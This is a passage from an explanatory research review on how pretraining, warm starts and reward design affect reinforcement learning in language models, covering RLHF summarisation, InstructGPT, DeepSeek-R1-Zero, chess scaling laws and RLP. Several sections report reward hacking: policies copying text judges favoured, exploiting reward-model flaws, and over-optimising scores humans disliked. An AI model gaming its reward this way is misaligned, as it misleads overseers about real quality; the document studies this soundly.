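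Ziegler and colleagues also trained the summarising policy with and without a supervised warm start. Without one, the policy learned to copy, taking whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles, compared with 6% and 30% with a warm start. Their explanation, which fits the exploration account, is that GPT-2 already copied occasionally and its copied summaries were accurate, so the reward strengthened copying.

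However, the initial frequency of copying cannot be the whole explanation. Before reinforcement learning, GPT-2 and the supervised model began their summaries with the source's first three words at similar rates: 1.3% and 1.5% for Reddit posts, and 10.4% and 9.4% for news articles. The warm start must have changed something else, such as the quality of the alternatives to copying or the model that the KL penalty kept the policy close to.

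The judges also preferred the copying policy to the one with a warm start, 80% of the time on Reddit posts and 74% on news. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each policy on each dataset, 26 of the copying policy's were accurate on Reddit and 29 on news, against 11 and 20 with the warm start. The researchers also suspected that hired judges looked for copied text as a quick test of accuracy. The policy had learned what the judges rewarded, but this was not quite the skill the researchers wanted.

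In a sentiment run, a coding error reversed the sign of both the reward and the KL penalty. The instructions had told judges to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, so the policy quickly learned to write only explicit text, however innocent the opening. The output was still natural language. Pretraining had made both explicit and cheerful text available to the policy, and the sign of the reward determined which became common.

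Stiennon and colleagues got better summaries after supervised training on Reddit users' own summaries and working more closely with the judges. People preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times as large. The 6.7-billion-parameter policy won about 65% of the time even after adjusting for length. These results do not prove that comparisons improve a model more than demonstrations of equal cost, because the researchers could not afford to collect a matching set of high-quality summaries.

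For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors wrote demonstrations and ranked responses. People preferred the largest version to GPT-3 85% of the time. That fell to 71% when Ouyang and colleagues put a carefully chosen prefix before GPT-3's prompts. A prefix doesn't change the model's weights, so GPT-3 could already produce some of the desired behaviour. Even with the prefix, GPT-3 did worse than the supervised model, and the model after reinforcement learning beat the supervised one in about 73% of comparisons.

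InstructGPT also answered questions about code and sometimes followed instructions in other languages, although such tasks were very rare in the fine-tuning data, which was more than 96% English. GPT-3 could already do these tasks with more careful prompting. Most likely, pretraining supplied the skills, and demonstrations and feedback made the model use them when asked. The final policy was trained on both demonstrations and feedback, so the result does not show how much each contributed.

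### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and the warm start

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, separated pretraining from demonstrations more clearly in its report *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its model DeepSeek-R1-Zero went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. DeepSeek prompted the model to write its reasoning and then an answer, each between its own markers, and a program rewarded correct answers and the correct format. At each of 10,400 steps, the model wrote 16 responses to each of 32 questions, about 5.3 million responses in all.

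Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The policy also learned to write much longer responses, in which it checked its work and tried other approaches. Accuracy and response length jumped after step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens.

A policy that starts with a 15.6% success rate earns reward fairly often. On a problem with that success rate, 93% of groups of 16 would contain at least one correct answer. Some problems were certainly harder, but the policy still had plenty of successes to learn from. The run therefore shows that a strong base model can learn without a warm start, but it is little evidence about tasks on which the base model almost never succeeds.

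R1-Zero had no separate demonstration stage, but its base model had already seen a great many worked solutions in pretraining. The base model has 671 billion parameters and was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. According to the supplement to the *Nature* version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), this text included a significant volume of reasoning and many answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says that it did not add these answers on purpose. It credits exposure to this text with enabling the model to generate "plausible solution candidates", which reinforcement learning could then select and improve.

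Its responses were often hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, the main languages of its pretraining text. It was also weak at writing and at open-ended questions. For the successor, DeepSeek-R1, the company first trained the model on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning, which it calls cold-start data. It then used reinforcement learning, with an added reward for keeping to one language. This reward slightly lowered performance on the tasks.

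DeepSeek then sampled responses from the improved policy, kept the good ones and used them for another round of supervised training. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which summarises the original report, puts this set at about 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and role-play. DeepSeek finished with a second stage of reinforcement learning.

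The finished model scored 79.8% on the mathematics test, according to Nature Asia, less than two points above R1-Zero. This suggests that the additional stages improved readability and general usefulness more than mathematics. The comparison is imperfect because R1 had two stages of reinforcement learning, and the second also covered general requests.

DeepSeek's researchers suggest that a warm start can even limit exploration, because human solutions often leave out the checking and reconsidering that help a model. R1-Zero's success is consistent with this idea but does not prove it. R1 had a warm start and did at least as well, perhaps because its examples already contained long reasoning with these steps.

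Human preferences played a small part in this training. DeepSeek trained the reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of responses judged by another language model, DeepSeek-V3. It used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the second stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training with them led the policy to exploit flaws in the reward model. R1-Zero is therefore good evidence that a base model can supply exploration when rewards come from checking answers, but it does not show whether a policy trained without demonstrations could learn as much from human judgements. The reward model trained on those judgements would have to stay reliable over millions of responses.

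DeepSeek also compared two ways of improving smaller models. It applied R1-Zero's reinforcement learning procedure directly to a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, and it trained small models to imitate R1's responses, which is called distillation. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that distillation gave better results.

An exploration account would predict this, since training on R1's responses gives a small model solutions that it would rarely find alone. But a demonstration carries far more information than a pass-or-fail grade, so distillation could win even if the small model's own samples included some good solutions. The comparison does not distinguish between these explanations.

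### What comes before reinforcement learning now

The warm start has remained standard. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how the company trained a later family of models. For each field, such as mathematics, coding or following instructions, it first trained the base model on high-quality examples, then applied GRPO with reward models suited to the field to produce a specialist. Finally, a single model learned from all the specialists. This model writes its own responses, and training moves its token probabilities towards those of the specialists, so it gets guidance on every token instead of one score at the end of the response.

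*What Broke & Why* (2026) finds the same sequence of imitation followed by reinforcement in reports on the Qwen3 models. It also notes that leading developers repeat this cycle, with each stage producing material for the next. R1's second round of supervised training, for example, used some responses generated by a model that had already been through reinforcement learning. By then, part of the "prior" was itself a product of reinforcement learning, and the original base model might rarely have written such responses.

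Many developers also change the base model before reinforcement learning begins. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, describes a stage called mid-training, which typically uses 100 billion to 500 billion tokens of selected text with extra mathematics, science and code. This stage is meant to make habits such as checking, backtracking and dividing a problem into parts more common, so that reinforcement learning can amplify them. Developers evidently believe that the starting distribution matters. Their recipes are weaker evidence that it matters because it aids exploration, since the same text also adds to the model's knowledge.

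### Rival explanations of what pretraining supplies

One rival explanation for why pretraining helps is that it improves the reward model's judgement, rather than the policy's exploration. In Stiennon and colleagues' experiments, doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, while doubling its size raised it by about 1.8. Their larger reward model also scored an original summary higher than a version with the people's roles reversed in 97% of cases. A randomly initialized reward model would have had to learn to distinguish who did what to whom from the comparisons alone. Model size is only a rough stand-in for pretraining, but these results make it likely that much of the reward model's judgement came from pretraining.

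The reward model's need for pretraining cannot explain every case. Ranzato and colleagues' networks and R1-Zero both got their rewards from programs, which need no pretraining, yet the networks that started with random weights failed and the pretrained R1-Zero succeeded. With human feedback, it is unclear whether pretraining matters more for the policy's exploration or for the reward model, because a random reward model could ruin a run even if the policy explored well.

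Pretraining also provides the reference model for the KL penalty. Stiennon and colleagues use this penalty to keep the policy exploring instead of settling on one kind of answer, and to keep its outputs close to those the reward model was trained on. When they weakened the penalty far enough, the reward model's scores kept rising while human judges liked the summaries less. A run can therefore succeed because the reference model keeps the reward reliable, even if the policy would have found good responses without it.

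R1-Zero was only weakly anchored to its base model. Its KL penalty constant was 0.001, so raising a one-in-a-million response to near certainty would incur a penalty of about 0.014, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps. A strong anchor to the base model is therefore unnecessary when a program checks the answers. InstructGPT, by contrast, got worse at some standard tests of reading and translation even with a KL penalty, and Ouyang and colleagues had to mix in more next-token training to reduce the decline.

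Useful representations are the alternative explanation hardest to separate from exploration, because the same weights provide both. A possible test is to keep a pretrained network's inner layers but replace its final layer with random weights. The network would retain most of its features but output nearly random tokens. If reinforcement learning then failed, good features alone would not be enough. None of these projects ran such a test.

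A complete test for human feedback would also have to vary the reward model and the anchor separately from the policy. Replacing GPT-2 with a random network in Ziegler and colleagues' experiment would change all three at once. The judges would have only gibberish to compare, the reward model and the policy would both lack useful language features, and the KL penalty would keep the policy close to random text.

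## Experiments that vary how much pretraining comes first

R1-Zero started from a finished base model, so its success doesn't show how much of that pretraining it needed. A more direct test is to start a separate reinforcement learning run from each of several points in pretraining. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) did this with a one-billion-parameter language model that they pretrained from scratch on 50 billion tokens.

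They saved copies of the network, called checkpoints, during pretraining and trained each one on mathematics problems in three ways: reinforcement learning alone, supervised training on one written solution per problem, and the same supervised training followed by reinforcement learning on the same problems. The reinforcement learning used GRPO with 32 responses per problem. A program rewarded correct final answers and gave a small extra reward for the right format.

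### Learning after four billion tokens

After 4 billion tokens of pretraining, the model solved about 2% of the problems in GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics, with one attempt at each. Reinforcement learning alone raised this to about 18%. From 10 billion tokens onwards, reinforcement learning alone did better than supervised training alone and about as well as the two combined, although its only training data was the model's own attempts.

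Reinforcement learning was already useful after pretraining on a fifth of the roughly 20 billion tokens that a common rule of thumb recommends for a model of this size. The checkpoint was far weaker than the models from about 2024 that RLHF Book's *Lecture 5* treats as the minimum, so how strong a base model has to be seems to depend on how hard the problems are.

This early checkpoint was still far from random weights. Mathematics made up 20% of the pretraining text, and scientific papers another 5%. If the mixture stayed constant, the model had trained on about 800 million tokens of mathematics by the time it reached 4 billion tokens in total. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary web text contains much less mathematics, and they report no run that started from random weights.

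A success rate of 2% is also high enough to provide a regular signal. If all problems were equally hard, about 48% of groups of 32 responses would contain at least one correct answer. Bansal and colleagues measured the 2% with eight worked examples in the prompt. The rate without them was presumably lower, but the policy evidently still produced enough correct answers to learn from.

For checkpoints between 4 and 10 billion tokens of pretraining, some runs improved greatly and others hardly at all, although they differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the random choices during training. According to a companion blog post, *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026), the researchers ran four seeds for these checkpoints and reported the best. The 18% therefore shows what reinforcement learning can achieve at this stage, but a typical run may do worse.

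In one failed run, the reward on the training problems rose almost exactly as it did in a successful run, but the reward on held-out problems stopped rising at about 10%, all of it for formatting. The model's chance of solving a GSM8K problem in 32 attempts fell. The blog post suggests that the policy had learned superficial patterns instead of sound reasoning. This problem disappeared by 10 billion tokens of pretraining.

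In a separate experiment, the researchers selected problems that a model had solved in at most 8 of 64 attempts, then trained on them with either 5 or 64 responses per problem. Using 5 responses led to similar final accuracy with less computation. This may be because, at a success rate of one in 64, a group of 64 responses is about eight times as likely as a group of 5 to contain a correct answer but takes about 13 times as much computation.

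### Harder problems and targeted text

Reinforcement learning alone was less effective on MATH, a set of competition problems. It improved on the checkpoints by 5% to 10%, according to the blog post, but never matched supervised training.

Bansal and colleagues tried two ways to close this gap. They first pretrained a four-billion-parameter model on the same 50 billion tokens. It scored higher before and after reinforcement learning, but gained no more from it than the smaller model did. They then pretrained a new one-billion-parameter model with an extra 10 billion tokens, mostly mathematics. This model gained much more, and reinforcement learning alone matched supervised training.

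The extra text included more than 1.1 billion tokens of worked solutions to MATH-style problems, some written as conversations and others as computer programs. It probably made the rewarded behaviour itself more common, which fits the theoretical results on coverage. The researchers did not try adding 10 billion tokens of ordinary text, so they cannot fully separate the effect of the kind of text from the effect of its amount. But a fifth more ordinary text seems unlikely to have had a larger effect than a fourfold increase in model size.

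The number of test problems a checkpoint could solve in a few attempts was a good predictor of its performance after reinforcement learning. Zhang, Neubig and Yue studied the same relationship on synthetic reasoning tasks in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (December 2025). According to Bansal and colleagues, they relate how much pretraining is needed to the base model's basic skills and to the difficulty of the problems used in reinforcement learning.

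All these thresholds come from experiments that checked whether answers were correct. With human judgements, the thresholds could be lower, because people can rank one wrong solution above another. They could also be higher if the reward model started from a weak checkpoint too and could not learn what the judges meant.

### Supervised stages and the range of solutions

Bansal and colleagues also measured pass@32, the chance that at least one of 32 responses is correct. Reinforcement learning applied directly to a checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32, so the model could solve more problems within 32 attempts. When a supervised stage came first, reinforcement learning still raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. They conclude that this sharpening, which others attribute to reinforcement learning itself, results largely from the supervised stage before it. They suggest that a model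 that has already seen solutions to the same problems has less need to find new ones.

However, the supervised stage raised pass@32 considerably, and only the reinforcement learning after it caused a small decline. From 10 billion tokens onwards, both routes ended with about the same pass@32. A simpler explanation is that whichever stage came first produced most of the available gain.

Like the 64-attempt test of Qwen3-8B, a test with 32 attempts can miss solutions that the base model rarely gives. If training raises the success rate on a problem from 1% to 10%, the chance of failing all 32 attempts falls from about 72% to 3%, so the problem usually counts as newly solved.

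The variety of the demonstrations mattered too. The problem set contained about 23 solutions per problem, and supervised training on all of them gave a higher pass@32 than either reinforcement learning alone or the combination. Varied solutions can show the model approaches it would seldom find by sampling.

Demonstrations that contain only answers can have the opposite effect. Han, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining*, trained a pretrained Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters to pick which of four vectors is at right angles to a given one. Its accuracy on test questions was 89% before this training. Reinforcement learning alone raised it to 93%. Supervised training on questions and answers, followed by reinforcement learning, lowered it from 89% to 80%, although accuracy on the training questions reached 100%.

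The supervised model had learned to answer without any steps, so during reinforcement learning it produced no reasoning for the reward to strengthen. The warm start clearly made useful behaviour rarer here, but the evidence comes from one small model on one artificial task. Demonstrations with worked steps might have avoided the problem.

Supervised training can also damage skills unrelated to the task. It lowered the average score of Bansal and colleagues' models on six benchmarks outside mathematics by 4 to 8 percentage points, while reinforcement learning left the average almost unchanged. *Scalpel vs. Hammer* (2025) also found that supervised training changed a model's weights more than reinforcement learning did, and suggested that this might explain why the model got worse at other tasks. Freezing parts of the network to prevent the damage gave inconclusive results.

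Bansal and colleagues then combined the two methods by averaging a supervised update and a reinforcement learning update at each step. Among the methods that used one written solution per problem, this gave the highest pass@32 at every checkpoint and preserved the model's other skills. Its pass@1 was lower than that of either method alone.

### A scaling law from chess

Repeating such experiments on language at many model sizes would be very expensive, so *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) used chess instead. Each move is written as four tokens from a vocabulary of only 81, and a program can check every move exactly.

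The chess networks went through the same training stages as language models. Pretraining taught networks of 5 million to one billion parameters to predict the next token in records of human games. A supervised stage then taught them to write out several possible continuations of a chess puzzle before choosing a move. Finally, reinforcement learning on other puzzles gave a reward of 1 if every move in the solution was right and 0 otherwise.

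The main experiment covered 36 combinations of model size and pretraining length, using networks of 20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters. For puzzles of intermediate difficulty, the results fitted the formula

$$R = f(L) + g(N,T)\,\log_{10}\frac{C_{\mathrm{RL}}}{C_{\mathrm{ref}}}.$$

Here $R$ is the share of puzzles solved in one attempt, $L$ is the pretrained network's loss on human games outside its training data, $N$ is its number of parameters, and $T$ is the number of pretraining tokens. $C_{\mathrm{RL}}$ is the computation used for reinforcement learning, and $C_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a fixed reference amount.

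Pretraining enters this formula twice. The function $f$ gives the score at the reference amount of reinforcement learning, and it rises as the pretraining loss falls. The function $g$ gives the extra score from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, and it grows with both pretraining tokens and model size. In the fits, ten times as many pretraining tokens increased this extra score by about 1.7 percentage points.

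Pretraining loss explained 98% of the variation in score between runs after the reference amount of reinforcement learning, compared with 70% straight after the supervised stage. A network's score before reinforcement learning can therefore be a misleading guide to how well it could perform afterwards.

The formula has no upper limit, but the share of puzzles solved cannot exceed 100%. Shen and colleagues could estimate a ceiling only for the smallest networks in the sweep, because larger ones would have needed about ten times as much reinforcement learning to level off. Across ten networks of 20 million parameters, the estimated ceilings ranged from 12% to 47% and were higher for networks with lower pretraining loss. These networks differed in how long they had been pretrained, so pretraining appears to affect the final share of puzzles solved as well as the speed of learning.

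When the compute budget was small, nearly all of it was best used for pretraining. As the budget grew, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% for the 20-million-parameter network. The fitted formula gives a smaller rise across model sizes, from about 20% at 50 million parameters to 28% at 680 million. Many nearby splits did almost equally well, so the upward trend is more reliable than the exact shares.

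These shares apply to pass@1. For pass@16, reinforcement learning added little except in the smallest network, and further pretraining was often a better use of compute. The supervised stage also affected the range of solutions. Training on the winning moves alone improved pass@1 at every network size, but adding the written-out continuations gave the larger networks a higher pass@16. This fits Han and colleagues' finding that demonstrations without reasoning can leave fewer solutions for reinforcement learning to reinforce.

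Shen and colleagues found a similar pattern in language. They pretrained a one-billion-parameter model on a mathematical corpus, took 14 checkpoints between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens, and put each through supervised training and reinforcement learning. Longer pretraining led to higher scores and faster gains from reinforcement learning.

The formula's predictions were off by about 2 percentage points on average for runs left out of the fit. When the researchers left out all the 680-million-parameter runs, the error rose to nearly 5 points, so the formula's predictions for much larger models are uncertain. Every run included pretraining and a supervised stage, so the experiment measures how much pretraining helps in this sequence but cannot establish that it is necessary. Pretraining is not necessary in chess, since DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to play from random weights.

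### Moves that the policy rarely chose

Shen and colleagues also used chess to track the probability of each correct move through training. They compared a 50-million-parameter network's policy after the supervised stage with its policy after reinforcement learning. Because the network generates a different line of reasoning each time, they averaged each move's probability over 128 samples.

On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that were already among the policy's three most probable. On harder puzzles, it more often raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the top three, but it also more often strengthened wrong moves that were already probable while the correct move stayed outside the top three. In one hard puzzle, the pretrained network assigned about 95% probability to a wrong move and almost none to the correct one. After reinforcement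 learning, the correct move ranked first, although another wrong move remained likely.

The test positions did not appear in the training puzzles, so the rare moves must have become more likely there because training on other positions changed the shared weights. This is direct evidence for an effect that the simplest theoretical models leave out.

The experiment provides less evidence about extremely rare behaviour. A move with a probability of 5% would appear in about a third of groups of eight samples, far more often than a one-in-a-million move would. Shen and colleagues did not report separate results for moves that started with probabilities much lower than 5%.

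They also tested whether reinforcement learning only exaggerates the policy's existing preferences. If it did, raising every move's probability to the same power and rescaling would turn the old policy into the new one. The best-fitting power accounted for only about 17% of the difference between the two policies, so the changes depended heavily on the position. The policy also got better at proposing good moves in its written reasoning, but it still struggled with solutions that required looking many moves ahead.

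### The case for reward in place of prediction

Some researchers think heavy reliance on pretraining is a mistake. Shen and colleagues cite David Silver and Richard Sutton's "era of experience" (2025) as an example of the view that systems should learn from interaction and its results to go beyond imitation. Han and colleagues make a similar argument about language models and propose replacing next-token pretraining with reinforcement learning from the start.

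Han and colleagues worry that a network can predict text by exploiting superficial patterns. In a list of sums, it may learn that a plus sign usually follows a certain kind of token without learning to add. Most text also gives conclusions without the reasoning behind them. For these reasons, they suspect that pretraining leaves a model with poor reasoning habits that later reinforcement learning cannot undo.

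The main precedent comes from Go, where AlphaGo first imitated human games and then improved through reinforcement learning. Its successor, AlphaZero, skipped the imitation and became stronger. Because the two systems also differed in other ways, Han and colleagues ran their own comparison on a small 9×9 board. One agent started from random weights and used only reinforcement learning. The others first imitated games by the top 100 players, then trained with reinforcement learning and a KL penalty.

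The agent that started from random weights won every game against one that only imitated. Against agents trained with both imitation and reinforcement learning, it won 92% of games when their KL penalty was strong and 66% when it was weaker. Han and colleagues accept that without a penalty, and with unlimited training, both approaches could reach the same optimum. The experiment is therefore better evidence that staying close to human play weakens an agent than that imitation does lasting harm. In Minecraft, by contrast, removing the penalty stopped Baker and colleagues' agent from progressing.

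Go is also unusually favourable to learning from scratch. When an agent plays against a copy of itself, one side wins every game, so success is common however badly both sides play. According to a discussion on the Dwarkesh Podcast, AlphaGo's search through possible continuations also found a better move at every turn, so training did not depend on inferring from the final result which moves had been good.

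Even a game of Go between two random players has a meaningful winner, because the rules award the game to whoever controls more of the board. A person comparing two samples of random text also picks a winner, but has no such rule to base the choice on.

Han and colleagues' evidence from language is weaker. They asked several models to write short programs in an obscure programming language with eight commands. When the task was to print a two-letter word, GPT-4o succeeded in at most 13% of cases and OpenAI's o1 in 64% to 71%. Han and colleagues attribute o1's advantage to extensive reinforcement learning, but o1 had that training after ordinary pretraining, so the result supports adding reinforcement learning more than removing next-token prediction. Their test with vectors also began from a pretrained model, because they consider reinforcement learning from scratch infeasible in a language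 with about 40,000 tokens.

Han and colleagues propose starting instead with artificial tasks that use very few tokens, such as logic games, and gradually making them harder. Developers would then keep the middle layers of the trained network and fit new input and output layers for language. The researchers did not test this transfer, and they warn that badly chosen tasks could restrict later exploration just as human text might.

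### Rewards taken from the text itself

Other researchers keep the pretraining text but use it to calculate a reward. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, reward a model for reasoning that helps it predict the next token. For a chosen position in a document, the method works as follows:

1. The model reads the text up to that position and samples several short passages of reasoning, which the researchers call thoughts.
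2. After each thought, the model gives a probability to the token that actually comes next in the document.
3. A slowly updated copy of the model gives a probability to the same token without any thought.
4. The reward is the difference between the logarithms of these two probabilities.
5. Training makes thoughts with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

In symbols, the reward for a thought $c$ before token $x_t$ is

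$$r(c)=\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t},c)-\log \bar p(x_t\mid x_{<t}),$$

where $x_{<t}$ is the preceding text and $\bar p$ is the slowly updated copy. If a thought raises the probability of the right token from 0.2 to 0.4, its reward is about 0.69. If it lowers the probability to 0.1, the reward is −0.69. Even a thought that raises it only to 0.21 earns about 0.05.

RLP therefore avoids both rare and late rewards. Every thought gets a score after a single prediction, and two thoughts almost never get exactly the same score. The method needs no human judge or answer checker. In principle it could apply to every token in a document, although the researchers used one randomly chosen token per document.

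They tested RLP on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a pretrained model with 1.7 billion parameters. The table gives average scores on mathematics and science benchmarks. The last column shows the scores after all three versions went through the same supervised training and reinforcement learning with checked answers.

| Extra training | Score before later stages | Score after later stages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3 | 39.3 |
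| More next-token prediction | 30.9 | 39.9 |
| RLP | 36.0 | 42.5 |

RLP still performed better than next-token training when the latter used 35 times as much text to match RLP's computation. On a 12-billion-parameter model, RLP raised the average score from 42.8 to 61.3. It can thus improve the starting point for later reinforcement learning. But its reward measures only how well the model predicts existing documents, so it cannot replace human judgements about which answers are helpful.

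Two related methods use the text differently. Reinforcement Pre-Training (RPT), by Dong and colleagues (2025), gives a prediction full reward if it matches the text and none otherwise. Hatamizadeh and colleagues note that RPT often uses a smaller model to filter out tokens that are too easy to predict. RLPT, from *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* by Li and colleagues (2025), has the model reason about the next sentence and scores the result against the original document.

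RLP and the published tests of RPT both started from models that had already been trained. RLP used pretrained models, and its developers describe it as a method for the last phase of pretraining. They also point out that the RPT tests used models that had already learned to reason by imitating stronger ones. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* notes that methods that apply reinforcement learning to pretraining text often rely on a model already trained by next-token prediction.

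RLP would probably learn very slowly from scratch. A random network gives the next token nearly the same tiny probability whatever thought comes before it, so the rewards would hardly vary and, as Razin and colleagues proved, the gradient would be small. RLP also updates the network only through the tokens of its thoughts, with no ordinary next-token loss, so nothing would directly teach a random network to predict text.

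If the reward were for guessing the exact next token, a random network with GPT-2's vocabulary would earn it about once in 50,000 attempts, compared with once in $10^{47}$ for the ten-token answer. If it guessed every token of a 50-billion-token corpus without improving, it would earn about a million rewards. Ordinary next-token training uses the correct token at all 50 billion positions, whether or not the network would have guessed it.

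## Experiments that make the rewarded behaviour rare

Changing the amount of pretraining alters a network's knowledge, features and habits all at once. In a narrower test, Clay and colleagues raised or lowered the probability that finished language models would write one particular sentence, then rewarded the models for writing it.

The sentence was the 14-word line about life and a box of chocolates from the film *Forrest Gump*, written without punctuation. To raise its probability, the researchers fine-tuned each model on film quotations, a fifth of which were this line. To suppress it, they trained the model to minimise its probability. Reinforcement learning then gave a reward of 1 for the exact line, somewhat less if the response contained extra words, and 0 for anything else. The table shows how often each model wrote the line in 10,000 samples before and after reinforcement learning.

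| Model | Probability raised | Unmodified | Probability suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.8% → 100% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 28.75% → 99.6% | 3.52% → 99.9% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.04% → 98.7% | 0.48% → 10.0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 7.96% → 92.5% | 0.31% → 0.71% | 0% → 0% |

The clearest comparison is between two versions of Qwen2-7B. The unmodified model at first wrote the line about once in 28 attempts, made no visible progress for 40 steps, and then learned to write it almost every time. The version with the line suppressed learned nothing from the same reward. Qwen3-8B is larger, but it never wrote the line without being fine-tuned to do so, so its size did not help.

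Some of the weaker runs may still have been learning slowly when they ended. In the one-number model of learning from reward, a policy that starts at 0.48% takes three to six times as long to reach 50% as one that starts at 3.52%. Qwen3-1.7B was already 20 times as likely to write the line at the end of its run as at the start. A measured rate of 0% also does not prove that the true rate is zero.

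### One mathematics problem, two rewards

Clay and colleagues repeated the test on a problem from the 2025 AIME, the American mathematics competition. It asks how many pairs of integers between −100 and 100 satisfy

$$12x^2 - xy - 6y^2 = 0.$$

The left side factors into $(4x-3y)(3x+2y)$. The first factor is zero for 51 pairs and the second for 67. Both counts include (0, 0), so the answer is $51 + 67 - 1 = 117$.

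The outcome reward was 1 for the answer 117 and 0 for any other answer. For the process reward, another language model with 32 billion parameters checked each response for five steps: starting a correct factorisation (0.05), relating $x$ to $y$ (0.05), applying the limits of ±100 (0.10), counting the pairs for one factor (0.15), and subtracting the double-counted pair (0.25). Later steps earned more to discourage the policy from completing only the easy ones. A response earned 0.6 for answering 118 or for completing all five steps without reaching 117, and 1 for the correct answer. The researchers also deducted points for repeating reasoning without making progress and for leaving out a final answer.

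They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and measured its success rate on 128 samples.

| | Probability raised | Unmodified | Probability suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 26.6% | 3.92% | 0% |
| After outcome reward | 85.9% | 10.2% | 0% |
| After process reward | 86.7% | 92.2% | 0% |

The unmodified model started at almost the same success rate as Qwen2-7B did on the film line, but with an outcome reward it reached only 10.2%, while Qwen2-7B reached 99.9%. The number of correct answers rose from about five to 13, barely more than chance could produce. The policy must have earned some rewards, because one attempt in 25 was right. The difference may arise because every success on the film task strengthens the same 14 words, while a mathematics problem can be solved correctly in different ways. The models and tasks also differed in other ways, so these results do not identify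 a success rate above which training works.

A theoretical toy model in *Physics of RL* also suggests that there is no single threshold. It describes when training will favour reasoning aimed at the reward itself over habits that happen to earn it. The rarer this reasoning is at the start, the more varied the tasks have to be for training to favour it, and enough variety can make up for a very low starting probability.

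The process reward made a large difference to the unmodified model, but the researchers had to know the solution to write it. They chose the five steps, decided how much to reward each one, and anticipated the most likely wrong answer. The reward therefore supplied much of the information that a demonstration would have. The policy still did more than copy, since some of its correct solutions differed from the worked solution used to raise the other model's probability, and its final success rate was slightly higher than that model's.

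### Limits of partial credit

These results support only a weaker version of Clay and colleagues' view that partial credit can teach a model almost entirely new behaviour. When the process reward succeeded, the starting rate was 3.92%, which is low but far from negligible. The suppressed model never gave the right answer under either reward.

The suppressed model's average process reward rose to about 0.6, the most a response could earn without the correct answer. The model had apparently learned to complete the steps or to answer 118. Going from 0.6 to 1 required writing 117, so at that point the process reward was as sparse as the outcome reward.

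The film task shows a similar limit. Clay and colleagues replaced the all-or-nothing reward with one based on edit distance, the number of single-character changes that would turn the response into the target. With this reward, Qwen3-1.7B rose from 0.48% to 48.8%, but Qwen2-1.5B rose only from 0.31% to 7.0%, and Qwen3-8B stayed at 0%. A reward for closeness also barely penalises small errors, so a response that adds the usual apostrophe to "youre" still earns about 0.99. The version of Qwen3-1.7B with a raised probability of writing the exact line ended up writing it less often under this reward than under the all-or-nothing one.

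A reward can also appear to credit every step and still depend on complete successes. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to find a path through a star-shaped network. Ten branches of ten points each led out from the centre. The model had to find the branch that ended at a given point, which it never did before training.

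VinePPO, one of the methods tested, scores a step by how much it changes the chance of eventually succeeding. It estimates this chance by having the policy try to finish the task several times from before the step and several times from after it. If all these attempts fail, every step scores zero. VinePPO failed, as did ordinary reinforcement learning and a method that rewards the policy for getting at least one of several attempts right. On a smaller network, where the model started with a success rate of about 20%, all the methods worked.

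Prakash and Buvanesh also used stronger models to finish the attempts. The two models they tried could solve the full task about 65% and 85% of the time, so at least half of the steps now received a nonzero score. The policy still never solved the task, and its responses often decayed into repeated words or characters. The researchers suspect that the stronger models were too different from the policy. Steps that help a stronger model may not help the policy.

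Theory suggests that process rewards can keep the amount of search from growing exponentially with the length of the solution, but the proof assumes a checker that always recognises a correct beginning. Clay and colleagues came close to having such a checker because they wrote their reward for a single known problem. VinePPO estimates which beginnings are good from how often they lead to success, and in this case no attempts succeeded.

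### What training strengthens instead

When the intended behaviour is missing and every other response earns the same reward, training has nothing to strengthen, as in the suppressed runs on the film line. If another response earns more than the rest, training strengthens that one. For example, the video-pretrained Minecraft agent that never learned to smelt iron still became good at the steps that come before smelting.

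Reasoning models often write "wait" before rechecking a step. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) found that if the base model lacks this habit, applying reinforcement learning directly to that model improves accuracy without introducing the habit. It comes from mid-training or from training on written reasoning.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied what happens when a checker accepts an easier behaviour in place of the intended one. They trained two models to add and subtract decimal numbers, using checkers they had deliberately made faulty. One version of the checker accepted any answer close enough to the right one. By about step 50, nearly all wrong answers fell within the accepted range, so almost every response earned the same reward and the policy stopped improving.

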